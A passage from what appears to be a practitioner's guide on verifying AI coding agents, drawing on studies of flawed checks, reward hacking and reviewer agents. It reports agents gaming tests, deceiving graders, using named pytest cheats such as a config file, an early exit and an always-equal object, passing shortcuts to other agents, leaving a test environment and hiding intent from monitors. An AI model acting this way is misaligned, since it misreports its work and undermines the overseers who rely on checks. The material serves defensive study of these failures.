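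Average false reject rates can also hide checks that reject everything. *VerifierBench* (2026) tested model-written checks and found that such checks caused most of the false rejects. In one batch of 222 checks, between 68 and 75, depending on the set-up, failed all work on their task, right or wrong, and these accounted for more than 93% of the false rejects. Retrying can't help a worker that faces such a check. One trial on work known to be right would expose it, which is a good reason to run the harmless changes first.

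People who write gates seem to be especially bad at foreseeing false rejects. Before they began planting defects, Bhardwaj and colleagues found six faults in their gates by hand. The documentation already described three of the four that accepted wrong work, but neither of the two that rejected correct work. One of those two gates rejected a legitimate marker in a commit message, and the other rejected legal spacing in a list of software packages. Six faults are far too few to estimate a rate, but a failure of foresight is a plausible explanation, since an author who had thought of the legitimate case would have allowed for it.

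### What planted defects found in one catalogue

The fullest published measurement of this kind is Bhardwaj and colleagues' study of their own catalogue of 69 loops. The loops cover legal, financial, clinical and software tasks, such as balancing a ledger or completing a data protection agreement. All of their gates had passed review and had already been released to users.

The researchers planted two kinds of defect. Programs made the first kind by emptying a finished file, filling it with blanks or replacing it with filler text. An automatic test blocked any version of these programs that read a gate's code, to keep them from being tailored to the gates. Five AI agents wrote the second kind. They saw the stated purpose of a loop but not its gate, and had to make an edit that met the letter of the requirement but defeated its intent. One agent kept a required heading in a confidentiality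 agreement but reversed the obligation beneath it.

The tests exposed 47 faults in the gates. In 20 cases a gate accepted defective work, and in another 14 a gate still accepted it after a partial repair. In 11 cases a gate reported a fault in the work as a fault in the check, and in two a gate rejected sound work.

The measurement method also had faults. At first it silently skipped 24 loops because it could not run their kind of gate. Later, 84 of 233 altered files produced no verdict and were left out of the calculation, which made the remaining results look perfect. An owner should therefore report how many planted defects got a verdict, as well as how many passed.

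After the repairs, the check passed none of 209 planted defects, so its false accept rate was at most 1.8% with 95% confidence. It failed none of 62 harmless changes, so its false reject rate was at most 5.8%. The combined limit of 1.8% is too low for the second sort of defect, because only 38 of those were tested, which gives a limit of 9.2%.

Bhardwaj and colleagues had repaired the gates until these same defects stopped passing, so they did not trust the result of zero. To test it, they left the gates unchanged and planted a new kind of defect that kept a file's structure but removed its content. A document kept its headings with no text below them, and a program kept its functions with empty bodies. The gates accepted 14 of the 60 planted defects (23.3%, confidence interval 14.4% to 35.4%).

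The earlier programs destroyed whole files, including the headings, so a gate that checked only for headings caught all their defects. The researchers found one such gate by hand and repaired it, but left three similar gates unchanged. One of those three accepted a data processing agreement that contained only headings.

A pass is less reliable when the false accept rate is higher. If 30% of attempts are right and the false reject rate *r* is 5%, then 96% of accepted work is right at a false accept rate of 1.8%, compared with 64% at a rate of 23.3%.

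Even the second figure involved some judgement. The gates at first accepted 21 of 67 defects, or 31%, but the researchers then decided that seven of the 21 were not defects. In one of the seven, the task was to remove fixed delays from a set of tests, and emptying the tests had removed the delays. That decision seems reasonable, but they describe reviewing only the defects that had passed, which can only lower the rate.

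The larger limitation is that Bhardwaj and colleagues tested only their own system. They wrote the loops, the gates and the programs that planted the defects, so neither 1.8% nor 23.3% is a general rate for checks on agents. An owner can still copy the procedure. Once her check catches every defect she has planted, she should test it, unchanged, on a new kind of defect, preferably one that somebody else thought up.

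### Two faults that reviewers overlook

Most of the faulty gates passed when the thing they were supposed to check was missing. Bhardwaj and colleagues call this vacuity, a term from the formal verification of software. In their clearest example, a worker had to repair a set of accounts. The gate required total debits to equal total credits and every transaction to have a category. An empty ledger meets both conditions because both totals are zero and there are no transactions to categorize, so the quickest way to pass was to delete the accounts. The instructions forbade deleting rows, but the gate didn't check for deletions.

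A reviewer who reads such a gate line by line will find nothing wrong, since each condition is a sensible one. The gap can also be harder to see than an empty file. Another gate was meant to catch invented court cases in legal documents. It took the abbreviations of known law reports from a reference list, searched the document for citations that used them, and looked up each one. An invented case in a law report that was not on the list never came up in the search, so the document passed. That gate was weakest against exactly the citations it was there to catch. (The paper attributes all 47 faults to vacuity, which is hard to square with the two gates that rejected sound work.)

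The remedy is to make the check first confirm that the expected material exists. The repaired ledger gate looks for each original transaction by its identifier. A check that requires too much, however, can reject correct work, because a worker may have good reason to remove something. In the payment script, `--expect 1800` already protects the test suite against missing material. The replay has no such protection and would report no differences if the `recordings/` folder were empty. The owner should make it fail unless it has replayed as many payments as she recorded.

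It is easy to write a test that can pass without testing anything, even while thinking about that fault. The researchers searched their own 2,811 test functions and found 14 that had it. One was only hours old, and its author had spent that day repairing the same fault elsewhere.

In the other kind of fault, which Bhardwaj and colleagues call self-attestation, the material is present and the test is strict, but the thing under test supplies the answer. They had a program that installed software on a user's machine, and a test that ran the program against a stand-in for the machine. The stand-in reported success for every installation, but many real machines refuse that type of installation, so the test passed and the program failed for users. The payment check would have the same fault if it relied on a stand-in that the worker had written for the new library.

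Planted defects could not have exposed any of the three cases the researchers found, because planting a defect changes the work but not the machinery that judges it. Two commercial coding agents found the cases while auditing code they had not written, and nobody knows how many others they missed. A test for existence doesn't help either, since nothing is missing. The check has to take its answer from something the worker can't control. In `check.sh`, the count of unreached call sites would be self-attested if it came from a log that the migrated code writes about itself, so the owner should have the test runner record which lines ran.

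## How agents pass a check without doing the work

Unlike a planted defect, which doesn't change, a worker keeps editing until the check passes. If `check.sh` has a gap, some of those edits may pass without advancing the migration. A worker that passes without doing the task as intended is gaming the check, known in the research literature as reward hacking, after the reward a model receives for a good score in training.

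### Why a loop invites gaming

A loop ends at the first pass, even if the worker passed by a shortcut. Like other false accepts, shortcuts matter most when honest passes are rare. If 1% of attempts pass honestly and 2% pass by a shortcut, two thirds of the results the loop accepts will come from shortcuts.

Feedback from failed tests also makes cheating easier. A message such as "expected declined, got approved" shows an honest agent where to look, but it also reveals the value that would satisfy the test. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave agents programming tasks that could not be passed honestly. When the agents could submit several times and see which tests had failed, their pass rate on these tasks rose from 33% to 38%, and their pass rate on ordinary tasks rose from 80% to 83%.

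Access to the tests may contribute more to gaming than failing them does. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) examined when 55 gamed passes by Claude models occurred. The median was the agent's fourth turn, and in 16 cases the agent wrote the shortcut into its first version of the code, before running any tests. The number of consecutive failures predicted gaming no better than chance. The analysis was exploratory, and these agents could read the test file from the start, so they learned little from failure messages. Still, the results suggest putting any rule against shortcuts in the opening instruction, since a warning after the third failure may come too late.

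The worker's model doesn't change during the overnight run, so any general readiness to take shortcuts comes from its training. In training, a model attempts enormous numbers of scored tasks and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. If the training checks have gaps, the model can learn to exploit them and carry that habit into later jobs. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang et al., 2026) cites a training run that Anthropic rolled back because agents had learned to address reviewers their instructions never mentioned, and to game a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. The payment owner can't undo such a habit except by choosing another model, but she controls the check, the instructions and the number of attempts, which affect how often the habit succeeds.

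### The kinds of shortcut

Most shortcuts belong to one of four groups. In the payment service, they might look like this:

- **Changing or skipping tests.** The worker deletes the refund tests, or marks them as not applicable.
- **Fitting the code to visible cases.** The code gives the right answer for the card numbers in the tests and a wrong one for other cards.
- **Interfering with the scoring.** The worker leaves the tests alone but alters something they rely on, such as the way the program compares two values.
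- **Meeting the letter of a constraint.** The search for old calls finds none, because the worker has hidden the old library behind a new name.

Zhong and colleagues had a model classify the gamed passes on one set of tasks. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder had changed the tests in over 79% of cases, whereas OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) studied 2026 models and found that agents edited the test file in only 27 of 467 gamed runs. In the other 440, they changed their own code to fit the faulty test. The two studies used different tasks and instructions, so this doesn't prove that models' behavior has changed, but an owner who protected only the test files would have missed 94% of the gamed runs in Ozer and Nti's study.

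The finished files don't always show how an agent passed a check. In three of Ghosh's runs, the agent disabled the failing part of a test, ran the tests and restored the original in its next command. Comparing the test file before and after the run would have shown no difference.

### Tests that contradict the specification

Counting gamed passes usually requires someone to judge each piece of code. Zhong and colleagues avoided this by making the tests contradict the written specification. They took tasks from LiveCodeBench, where the agent writes a single function, and from SWE-bench, where it fixes a bug in a real project, and had a model alter the tests. In one version, the model changed a single test to require a wrong value, such as 3 where the specification implies 2. In the other, it added a copy of a test that required a different result from the original. The researchers instructed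 the agent to stop and explain any flawed test, so every pass was a violation.

GPT-5 did best of the eight models on the ordinary tasks. It also passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks that had one altered test and 54% of those with contradictory tests, but only 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench tasks with one altered test. Difficulty doesn't seem to explain the gap between the two benchmarks. Agents gamed the easier SWE-bench tasks more often, perhaps because even a shortcut requires some understanding of the code.

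The wording of the instructions had a large effect on the small tasks. When Zhong and colleagues told GPT-5 and o3 only to follow the specification and leave the tests alone, both passed over 85% of the contradictory LiveCodeBench tasks. Telling the models to stop at a flawed test, explain the flaw and not adapt the code to it cut the rate to 1% for GPT-5 and 33% for o3. On SWE-bench, similar strict wording lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%. An instruction that works for a single function may therefore be much less effective in a larger system such as a payment service.

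### What newer models do

Ozer and Nti tested the same idea on 2026 models, prompted by incidents such as the one in July when OpenAI's agents left a test environment seeking better scores. They wrote 20 small Python tasks, each with four sound tests and one that contradicted the specification. Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 had 240 runs between them, gamed the tests in none and reported the conflict in 238. GPT-5.6 Sol gamed the tests in 86% of its runs, Qwen3.7-Plus in 69% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 65%. Of two models added later, Kimi K3 gamed them in 69% of its runs and Gemini 3.6 Flash in all 120.

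Two model judges found that the agent's reasoning showed awareness of the conflict in 97% of the gamed runs. Asking GPT-5.6 Sol about its principles wouldn't have predicted the gaming, because it had refused the shortcut in all 200 hypothetical dilemmas that the researchers put to it earlier.

However, the instructions were ambiguous, because they told the agent to follow the specification and also that the task would be accepted when all tests passed. When Ozer and Nti added that the specification took priority and that reporting a conflict was acceptable, none of the seven models gamed any of the 280 runs. The high gaming rates therefore partly show which of two conflicting instructions a model follows. Kimi K3 clearly explained the conflict to the user in 84% of its gamed runs, which looks more like a debatable decision than deception, but Gemini 3.6 Flash never clearly explained it.

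Agents in a verification loop can fail repeatedly, which may make them more likely to game the check. Among the three models that gamed the original experiment, a prompt describing repeated failure and criticism raised the rate of gaming from 68% to 86%. But that comparison was exploratory. The planned test combined the failure prompt with a threat of shutdown, and its result was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

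Sonnet 5.5's clean record did not carry over to other tasks. On the *ImpossibleBench* version of LiveCodeBench, Ghosh found that it gamed 39 of 90 tasks that had one altered test, while Opus 5.5 gamed 5 of 90. Neither model passed any task with contradictory tests.

An agent given contradictory tests may also decide that the task is broken and repair it openly. To avoid this, Phan and colleagues used tasks that appeared possible. They made clear that the agent should do its own work, but planted a clue to something it should not use, such as another candidate's answer. In most categories, they counted any attempt to use that material as cheating, even if it failed. Average scores across ten categories ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7.

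A model's average cheating rate is a poor guide to how it will behave on a particular job. Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol never tried the shortcut of finding the existing fix when asked to fix software, but Opus 5.5 tried to cheat in 62% of mathematical research runs. Phan and colleagues warn that a low score shows only that an agent didn't take the opportunities to cheat that they had planted.

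### One model, three time horizons

Gaming also makes it hard to tell how capable a model is. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, the length of task the model completes half the time. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy the task disallows. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had run in the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

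| How METR counts the gamed runs | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure reliably |

The first figure may be too low, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had tried. The last credits it with work it didn't do. Leaving the gamed runs out sounds like a fair compromise, but it removes all the data on several of the most informative long tasks. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. (OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says that this changed none of its conclusions.)

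In Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the lowest estimate of how long a task the model can complete is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6's, and the highest is nearly seven working weeks. An owner who uses past passes to decide how long a job she can delegate has the same problem if she doesn't know which passes her agent got by doing the work.

### When a language model is the check

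When a language model judges the work, an agent can pass by influencing the judge, because it writes some of the text that the judge reads. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark in which agents handle email, calendars and shopping on a simulated phone. It compares two ways of checking the results, using 450 runs that people had labelled. Of the runs that a language model alone accepted, only 53% were right. The benchmark's own verifier compares every action that changes something on the phone with a reference, requires exact matches for items such as identifiers, and uses a model only for free text. Of the runs it accepted, 99% were right.

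Together with the other published figures, this implies that the model alone accepted about a third of the wrong runs, and the combined verifier about 1% or fewer. Not all those errors came from gaming, since a judge can also misread a run. But Froger and colleagues report that they found "judge-hacking" too, and they added checks against it to the model-based part of the verifier. The combined verifier required people to write reference actions for every scenario. The payment owner already has something similar in her recorded payments, so she has little reason to let a model decide whether a charge was correct.

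### What the defences cost

The easiest defence is to make the tests read-only. In *ImpossibleBench*, this stopped agents from changing the tests while still letting them solve the ordinary tasks. It worked best on models such as Claude Opus 4.1, whose main shortcut was to edit tests. However, agents could still fit their code to the test cases they saw.

Hiding the tests brought gaming close to zero. It also lowered success on the ordinary tasks, because an honest agent loses examples and error messages it needs. An owner can limit the loss by showing some tests and hiding the rest, as the payment owner did when she held out half of her recordings. But if the night's work fails on the held-out half, she doesn't find out until morning.

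Even hidden tests offer little protection if the worker can alter the machine they run on. The harness can prevent this by stopping the worker, copying out the finished files and running the check on a clean machine. Ghosh did this with containers, which are isolated environments that a program can create and discard. *GameEngineBench* (2026), a benchmark for work on a video-game engine, goes further by giving each attempt its own container with a read-only engine, no web access and no version history. It also keeps the hidden tests and the reference solution out of the container. The payment owner would have to put the new library's manual in such a container herself, since the worker couldn't look it up online.

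Blocking web access is easier than deciding afterwards whether an agent misused it. In *ProgramBench* (2026), models have to rebuild existing programs from scratch. When the agents had internet access but were told not to cheat, a majority of nine model judges flagged cheating on 20% to 36% of the tasks attempted by the three stronger models. The most common reason was that the agent had looked up source code. But the judges disagreed with one another on 40% to 57% of the tasks.

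A clean machine can still receive bad files, so the harness should copy over only the files that the worker had to change. For the payment service, that means the source code and not the tests, recordings or scripts. If it copies too few files, the check will reject honest work. For example, a migration may need a new entry in the list of installed libraries. If the harness doesn't copy that file, the service will fail the check even though it runs on the worker's machine.

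A measure with a smaller downside is to give agents an honest way to end a run, by flagging the task for a person. When Zhong and colleagues did this, GPT-5's gaming of the contradictory SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. The effect on Claude Opus 4.1 was much smaller. Success on ordinary tasks fell slightly, presumably because agents sometimes gave up on work they could have done. In the payment service, `blocked.md` serves this purpose, and the harness's own evidence of a stall limits its misuse.

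A single sentence can help as well. Ghosh ran Sonnet 5.5 on the same 60 impossible tasks with different sentences added to its instructions:

| Added sentence | Gamed tasks out of 60 |
|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| An AI reviewer will read the transcript | 8 |
| A person will review the work | 6 |
| The session is recorded | 6 |
| Do not special-case tests to make them pass | 1 |

The success rate on 30 ordinary tasks barely changed, but a test that small could reveal only a large drop. The sentence that mentioned no observer worked best, so the risk of detection probably doesn't fully explain the effect. Ghosh also gave the model a second command line, falsely described as unrecorded. The model still took four shortcuts, but it didn't use that command line to write any of them. Phan and colleagues found that reminders often reduced cheating but didn't reliably prevent it, and Gemini 3.8 Flash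 cheated more under one reminder.

Ghosh also recommends asking the agent, once it has finished, what it changed and what the user should know. The agents disclosed the shortcut when asked this after each of the 55 gamed passes. Sonnet and Opus produced 52 of those passes and hadn't mentioned the shortcut during any of those runs. The question takes one extra turn, and the payment owner could add it to every run. It doesn't replace the other defences, since these were simple tasks and another company's model might answer less candidly.

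### Attacking the check and repairing it

All these defences require the owner to guess where the worker might get past the checks. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), not the team that built Multi-step SWE, had agents look for the gaps and close them in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*. In an audit of 1,860 command-line tasks, agents told to find shortcuts got past the checks on 409 (22%) without seeing the checks' code.

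The method starts by moving the check to a separate machine, and then repeats four steps:

1. One agent, the hacker, reads the check's code and tries to get a pass without doing the task.
2. A model judges whether the pass was really a shortcut. If the hacker solved the task honestly, there is nothing to repair.
3. A second agent, the fixer, studies the attack and changes the check, the worker's environment or the list of files that the harness copies.
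4. The repair has to survive a review, accept known honest solutions again, and let a new agent solve the task without hints. If it fails, the fixer tries again.

The hacker then attacks the repaired check, for up to 15 rounds. Both agents used GPT-5.6 Luna, a relatively weak model, on 102 tasks from Terminal-Bench. To see whether the repairs would stop stronger models, the researchers told Claude Opus 5 and two others to attack the repaired checks. The table gives Opus 5's success rate per attempt.

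| State of the check | Honest solutions | Attack without help | Attack with known tricks | Attack with the check's code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% |
| On a separate machine | 94.4% | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% |
| After 2 rounds | 92.8% | 18.3% | 10.5% | 76.8% |
| After 5 rounds | 91.8% | 13.1% | 7.2% | 72.9% |
| After 15 rounds | 91.2% | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% |

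Separation accounted for most of the improvement against known tricks but barely helped against an attacker that could read the check. The first two rounds of repair then brought more than half of the remaining improvement. After 15 rounds, Opus 5 still got past the check in nearly two out of three attempts if it could read the code. The researchers had told the model to cheat, so these results don't measure how often agents game checks in ordinary use, but they do show the risk of leaving a readable copy of `check.sh` in the worker's folder.

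Repeating the attacks after each repair mattered because a repair often left another way to cheat the check. In one task, the fixer replaced a part of the check that the hacker had tampered with, and the hacker then found a way to tamper with the replacement. The researchers also tried collecting up to 15 successful attacks and repairing everything at once. Without the tests in step 4, Opus 5's attacks still succeeded 72.5% of the time when it could read the code, and the share of honest solutions that passed fell to 83.0%. With those tests, the share of honest solutions that passed stayed at 93.8%, but the attacks succeeded 83.3% of the time.

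Careless repairs can make a check reject honest work. Dropping all of step 4 from the full method reduced the share of honest attempts that passed to 71.2%. In one case, a repair accepted all 11 known solutions but left out a file that a new, legitimate solution needed, and only the fresh attempt exposed the fault. Even the full method reduced Gemini 3.1 Pro's honest passes from 92.5% to 84.5% on SETA, a collection of automatically generated tasks.

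The payment owner can try a small version in the afternoon. She gives a second agent a disposable copy of the service and the code of `check.sh`, and asks it to get a pass without migrating anything. After each repair to `check.sh`, she runs it on the harmless changes she used to measure false rejects and on a few call sites she has migrated by hand. As with the planted defects, she looks only at the failure count, which should stay at zero.

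### Will better training make the problem fade?

Some evidence suggests that newer models cheat less. Zhong and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 gamed tests less than the older Sonnet 3.7. A year later, Opus 5.5 gamed none of Ozer and Nti's tasks and had the lowest score on *CheatBench*. It was also the best of nine models in Multi-step SWE, so a model can be capable without cheating often. All seven models that Ozer and Nti tested behaved honestly once the instructions specified which requirement took priority.

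In *ImpossibleBench*, by contrast, stronger models generally gamed more. On matched tasks in *CheatBench*, older models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro cheated less than newer ones, even when they found an opportunity to. GPT-5.6 Sol, released about a year after GPT-5, set METR's record for detected cheating. Ghosh, however, found no steady trend with model strength. The mid-sized Sonnet 5.5 gamed far more often than the smaller Haiku 5.5 or the larger Opus 5.5.

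A fall in the rate of observed misbehaviour could also be misleading. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because more dangerous behaviour would probably have shown up too. If a later model shows far fewer faults, METR might worry more, since the model could have learned to evade detection. Ghosh cites an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which heavy training against a monitor taught a model to hide its intent while it kept gaming the checks.

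Most of these studies measure how often a model games a check when nobody has asked it to. Zeng and colleagues measured how often a model is able to game one, and their stronger models still found ways past checks that a weaker model had already attacked for up to 15 rounds. Training may make a model cheat less often without making it less able to cheat. An owner who keeps the same check as workers improve therefore relies increasingly on their tendency not to cheat, which varies between models and kinds of work. Before the payment owner moves her loop to a newer model, she should let that model attack the check.

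## Using other agents to review the work

`check.sh` measures only what a script can count, however well the owner protects it. She also wants readable code, an error message that makes sense to a customer whose card is declined, and call sites that handle the new error instead of hiding it. A review agent is a second agent that accepts or rejects a particular piece of work, and it can look for these things while she sleeps.

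### When a review agent is worth adding

A reviewer is useful for requirements that a script can't check, but it's a poor substitute for a script where one can be written, as the comparison of verifiers in *Gaia2* showed. The owner should therefore let the replay check the charges and ask the reviewer about what the replay doesn't cover.

A reviewer can also recheck work that has passed. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents programming problems in a setting that made cheating easy. The study used held-out tests, a model judge and a detector for edited test files to detect the cheating, and compared the results with human review. The model judge was highly effective when the cheating was unambiguous, and held-out tests improved detection only slightly. But cheating often looks odd in the code, so a reviewer that is good at spotting it may still miss honest mistakes such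 as two arguments in the wrong order, which look like normal code.

### A planner, a generator and an evaluator

In March 2026, Anthropic described a harness in which three agents build a web application. A planner expands a prompt of one to four sentences into a product specification, a generator writes the code, and an evaluator tests the result. The planner leaves out technical detail because a mistake in it would carry into everything built on it.

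In the first version, the generator built one feature at a time, in stages called sprints. Before each sprint, it proposed what it would build and how to verify it. The evaluator reviewed the proposal, and the two exchanged files until they agreed on a "sprint contract". One contract, for a video game's level editor, had 27 criteria. Because the generator helps set the criteria for its own work, the arrangement depends on the evaluator noticing weak ones. The payment owner doesn't need to take that risk, since she wrote her condition before the run.

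The evaluator then used Playwright, a tool that lets a program control a web browser, to click through the application as a user would and test the server and database behind it. It graded product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any grade fell below its threshold, the sprint failed and the generator received a list of faults.

At first the evaluator was too lenient. It found real problems, then reasoned that they were minor and approved the work. It also tested superficially and missed less obvious faults. The engineer who built the harness read the evaluator's logs, looked for verdicts that differed from their own, and rewrote the instructions to address them. The grading seemed reasonable only after several rounds of this. Anthropic still considers tuning a separate evaluator easier than making a generator critical of its own work.

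The engineer gave the same one-sentence request for a game maker to a single agent and to the full harness. In the single agent's version, characters appeared on screen but didn't respond to the controls. The harness produced a playable game, although a wall blocked part of the level. The harness run cost more than 20 times as much. The comparison doesn't show how much the evaluator contributed, because it covered only one request and the harness also had a planner, which specified 16 features.

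A later run with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, is more informative about the evaluator. The engineer dropped the sprints and had the evaluator test only the finished build, a music production program that took about four hours to make and cost about $124. The evaluator reported that users couldn't drag audio clips along the timeline. In the next round, it found that the record button switched on and off without capturing any sound. A script that only checked whether the button existed would have missed this. But the model can't hear, so the evaluator was less useful for judging the music.

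Anthropic concludes that an evaluator is worth its cost on tasks the model can't do reliably alone, and that which tasks these are changes with each new model. Agents failed most of the migrations in Multi-step SWE, so an overnight migration probably still justifies an evaluator.

In Anthropic's earlier experiments with web design, the engineer gave the grading criteria to the generator as well as the evaluator, and the first drafts improved even before any feedback. The owner of a long run can likewise tell the worker at the start of the run what the reviewer will look for. The engineer also sometimes preferred a middle version to the last one, so it is worth saving every version.

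### How a shortcut spreads from agent to agent

Agents that share files can also pick up bad habits from one another. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), at Meta and Duke University, demonstrated this in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, using agents that had learned to game a leaky test. The researchers first trained four small open-weight models (models that anyone can download) on hard programming contest problems. A model earned a reward when its code passed tests run by pytest, a common Python tool.

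The models could cheat the tests because pytest ran their code and loaded their files. A submission could include a configuration file that reported failed tests as passed, end the program with a success code before any failure was recorded, or return an object that compared as equal to everything. All four models had read synthetic documents about the test environment, and all four learned to cheat, though their instructions in training didn't mention cheating. In another version of the experiment, where the instructions described the tricks, forbidding them delayed and reduced the cheating but didn't prevent it.

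Hu and colleagues counted a submission as a confirmed hack only if it contained one of the three tricks, passed the leaky test and failed a stricter test that didn't use pytest. Their counts therefore exclude other kinds of gaming, such as writing the expected answers into the code.

They then paired two of the trained models with models that had not been through this training. One of the two, a version of Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, mostly used the configuration file. The other, a version of Gemma-3-12B, mostly used the early exit. The trick could spread in several ways:

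- **Code.** The new model saw a few of the trained model's passing submissions for other tasks, then wrote its own.
- **Shared memory.** Both models solved the same series of tasks, and the new model could read a record of both models' earlier submissions and test results.
- **Plans.** The trained model wrote a plan in ordinary language and the new model implemented it.
- **Feedback.** The new model saw the code examples, failed the test, and revised its work using the error output, for up to eight rounds.

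The table gives the rates of confirmed hacks when the trained model was the one that used configuration files.

| Model | Code, five examples | Shared memory | Plan, one attempt | Feedback, three examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 73.6% | 28.7% | 6.4% | 26.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.0% | 14.0% | 13.3% | 66.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.7% | 11.1% | 0.2% | 48.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.7% | 0.4% | 10.2% | 12.8% |
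| GPT-5.5 | 0.2% | 0.0% | Not tested | 14.5% |

The feedback figures in the last column cover only tasks on which the first attempt failed, and count a task if any later attempt was a hack. The figures for code and shared memory are shares of all the submissions the model wrote, and those for plans are shares of problems. GPT-5.5 therefore didn't become 70 times more likely to cheat, and its feedback rate also varied widely between repeated runs. But a model that shows no cheating on its first attempt can still start cheating after it fails, which is the only time a verification loop sends it back. The cheating examples stayed in the conversation throughout, so the result doesn't show that failure alone would have had this effect.

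The early exit spread less, with five examples of it leading Opus 4.7 to cheat in 15.2% of submissions. Hu and colleagues suggest that a configuration file looks like ordinary test equipment that a colleague might reuse, while a bare exit command looks unrelated to the task. They also warn that a low rate doesn't always mean good behaviour, since some models may have been unable to cheat this way.

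The trained Qwen model proposed the configuration file in 68.1% of its plans, and nearly all of its cheating plans openly stated the purpose. The coders still followed some of them. With a planner that had not learned to cheat, they produced almost no hacks. An owner who uses a planner should have the plan reviewed before anyone builds from it.

Asking another model to combine several submissions into one didn't always remove the shortcut. When the cheating submission had passed and three honest ones had failed, Opus 4.7 delivered a confirmed hack in 23.1% of cases for the configuration file and 42.7% for the early exit. If at least one honest submission had also passed, the rate was below 1% for every model. (Models that assigned tasks to other agents also tended to favour the cheating one, because its test record looked good.)

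These rates come from contest problems, a leaky test and teammates that had learned to cheat in training. An owner who runs one well-behaved model on a sealed test faces less risk. But in a loop that starts a new agent for each pass, later agents still read the code that earlier ones wrote. If the worker on the payment service hides the new error at the third call site, later passes may copy the pattern at the other 197.

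### When copying grows and when it dies out

Hu and colleagues also passed submissions down a chain of agents, with the trained model present only at the start. They derived a propagation factor that predicts whether a rare shortcut will become more or less common:

*k* × *h* / *u*

Here *k* is the number of examples each agent sees, *h* is the chance that it cheats after seeing exactly one cheating example, and *u* is its chance of passing the test without cheating when none of the examples cheat. If 1% of the shared submissions are hacks, an agent that sees five submissions has about a 5% chance of seeing a hack. If it copies the hack 10% of the time, it produces one in 0.5% of attempts. If it also passes without cheating in 25% of attempts, hacks make up about 2% of the submissions it shares, twice the share it received. The factor *kh*/*u* is 5 × 0.10 / 0.25 = 2, and the share will keep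 doubling while it is small. If the agent instead passes without cheating 80% of the time, the factor is about 0.6, and hacks become rarer until they disappear.

Shortcuts therefore spread most easily on hard tasks, where few honest solutions compete with them. For Gemini 3.1 Pro on its hard tasks, the estimated factor was 3.40 (95% confidence interval 1.44 to 6.34) when the cheating code included comments justifying the trick, and below 1 when it didn't. These comments became more common and more persuasive as the code moved down the chain, and later agents hid the exit command in otherwise normal-looking code.

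The formula predicted that the shortcut would stop growing once honest solutions added to the pool made up about 53% of the candidates. In tests, the shortcut persisted at 36% and declined at 53% and 69%.

### Self-review and separate reviewers

Hu and colleagues tried two remedies on coders that worked from the cheating Qwen model's plans. In one, self-review, the harness prompted the coder, in the same conversation, to check whether its code would solve the problem for any valid input, and to rewrite it if it merely passed the tests. This lowered the rate of confirmed hacks for every model, but most still produced some.

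Separate reviewers did better and blocked most of the hacks. The researchers told each reviewer model to act as a senior engineer and accept or reject the submission. Most reviewers accepted more hacks when the researchers added a line saying that all the automated tests had passed. With that line, they also generally accepted more hacks from closed commercial models than from open-weight ones, perhaps because the commercial models' code looked more professional.

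In a third arrangement, the harness returned each rejection to the planner and coder, which could try again. The reviewer could reject up to four times. Thirteen models took turns as coder and as reviewer. Every reviewer reduced the share of tasks that ended in a hack, several to zero or nearly zero, even though the harness had reported to them that the tests had passed.

Even the reviewers that let through almost no hacks rejected some solutions that the researchers had confirmed by hand were sound. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) similarly reports that models tend to overcorrect when judging whether code meets its requirements. On an overnight run, each mistaken rejection uses up time and sends the worker to repair code that was already correct.

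A reviewer reduces the spread of a shortcut only if it accepts hacks at a lower rate than other passing work. It multiplies the propagation factor by the first rate divided by the second, so a reviewer that rejects half of everything leaves the factor unchanged. To bring a factor of 3.40 below 1, a reviewer must accept hacks less than 29% as often as other passing work. The owner needs to know both rates, and she can estimate them with the planted defects and harmless changes she used on `check.sh`.

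### Why a reviewer can miss what the worker missed

A second opinion is most useful when its mistakes differ from those of the first. In 1986, some engineers hoped to make critical systems safe by running several versions of a program and taking a vote on their outputs. That year, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether different programmers make independent mistakes. They had 27 people at two universities write the same program from one specification, without consulting each other, and ran a million tests on every version. Most versions were very reliable, but they failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. Different programmers had made mistakes in the same difficult parts of the problem.

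A review agent can share much more with the worker than those programmers shared with each other, including the same conversation, underlying model and instructions.

Models judge their own work less accurately in the conversation where they wrote it, a problem that is easy to avoid by starting a new one for the review. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had models rate the same piece of work in different settings. In a new conversation, a model rated a random working patch above a random failing one about 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when the model rated its own patch one turn after writing it, and to 89% when it wrote and rated the patch in a single response. The models mainly overrated patches that didn't work. In another test, rating in the same conversation made a model five times as likely to approve a patch that had followed malicious instructions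 planted in the code.

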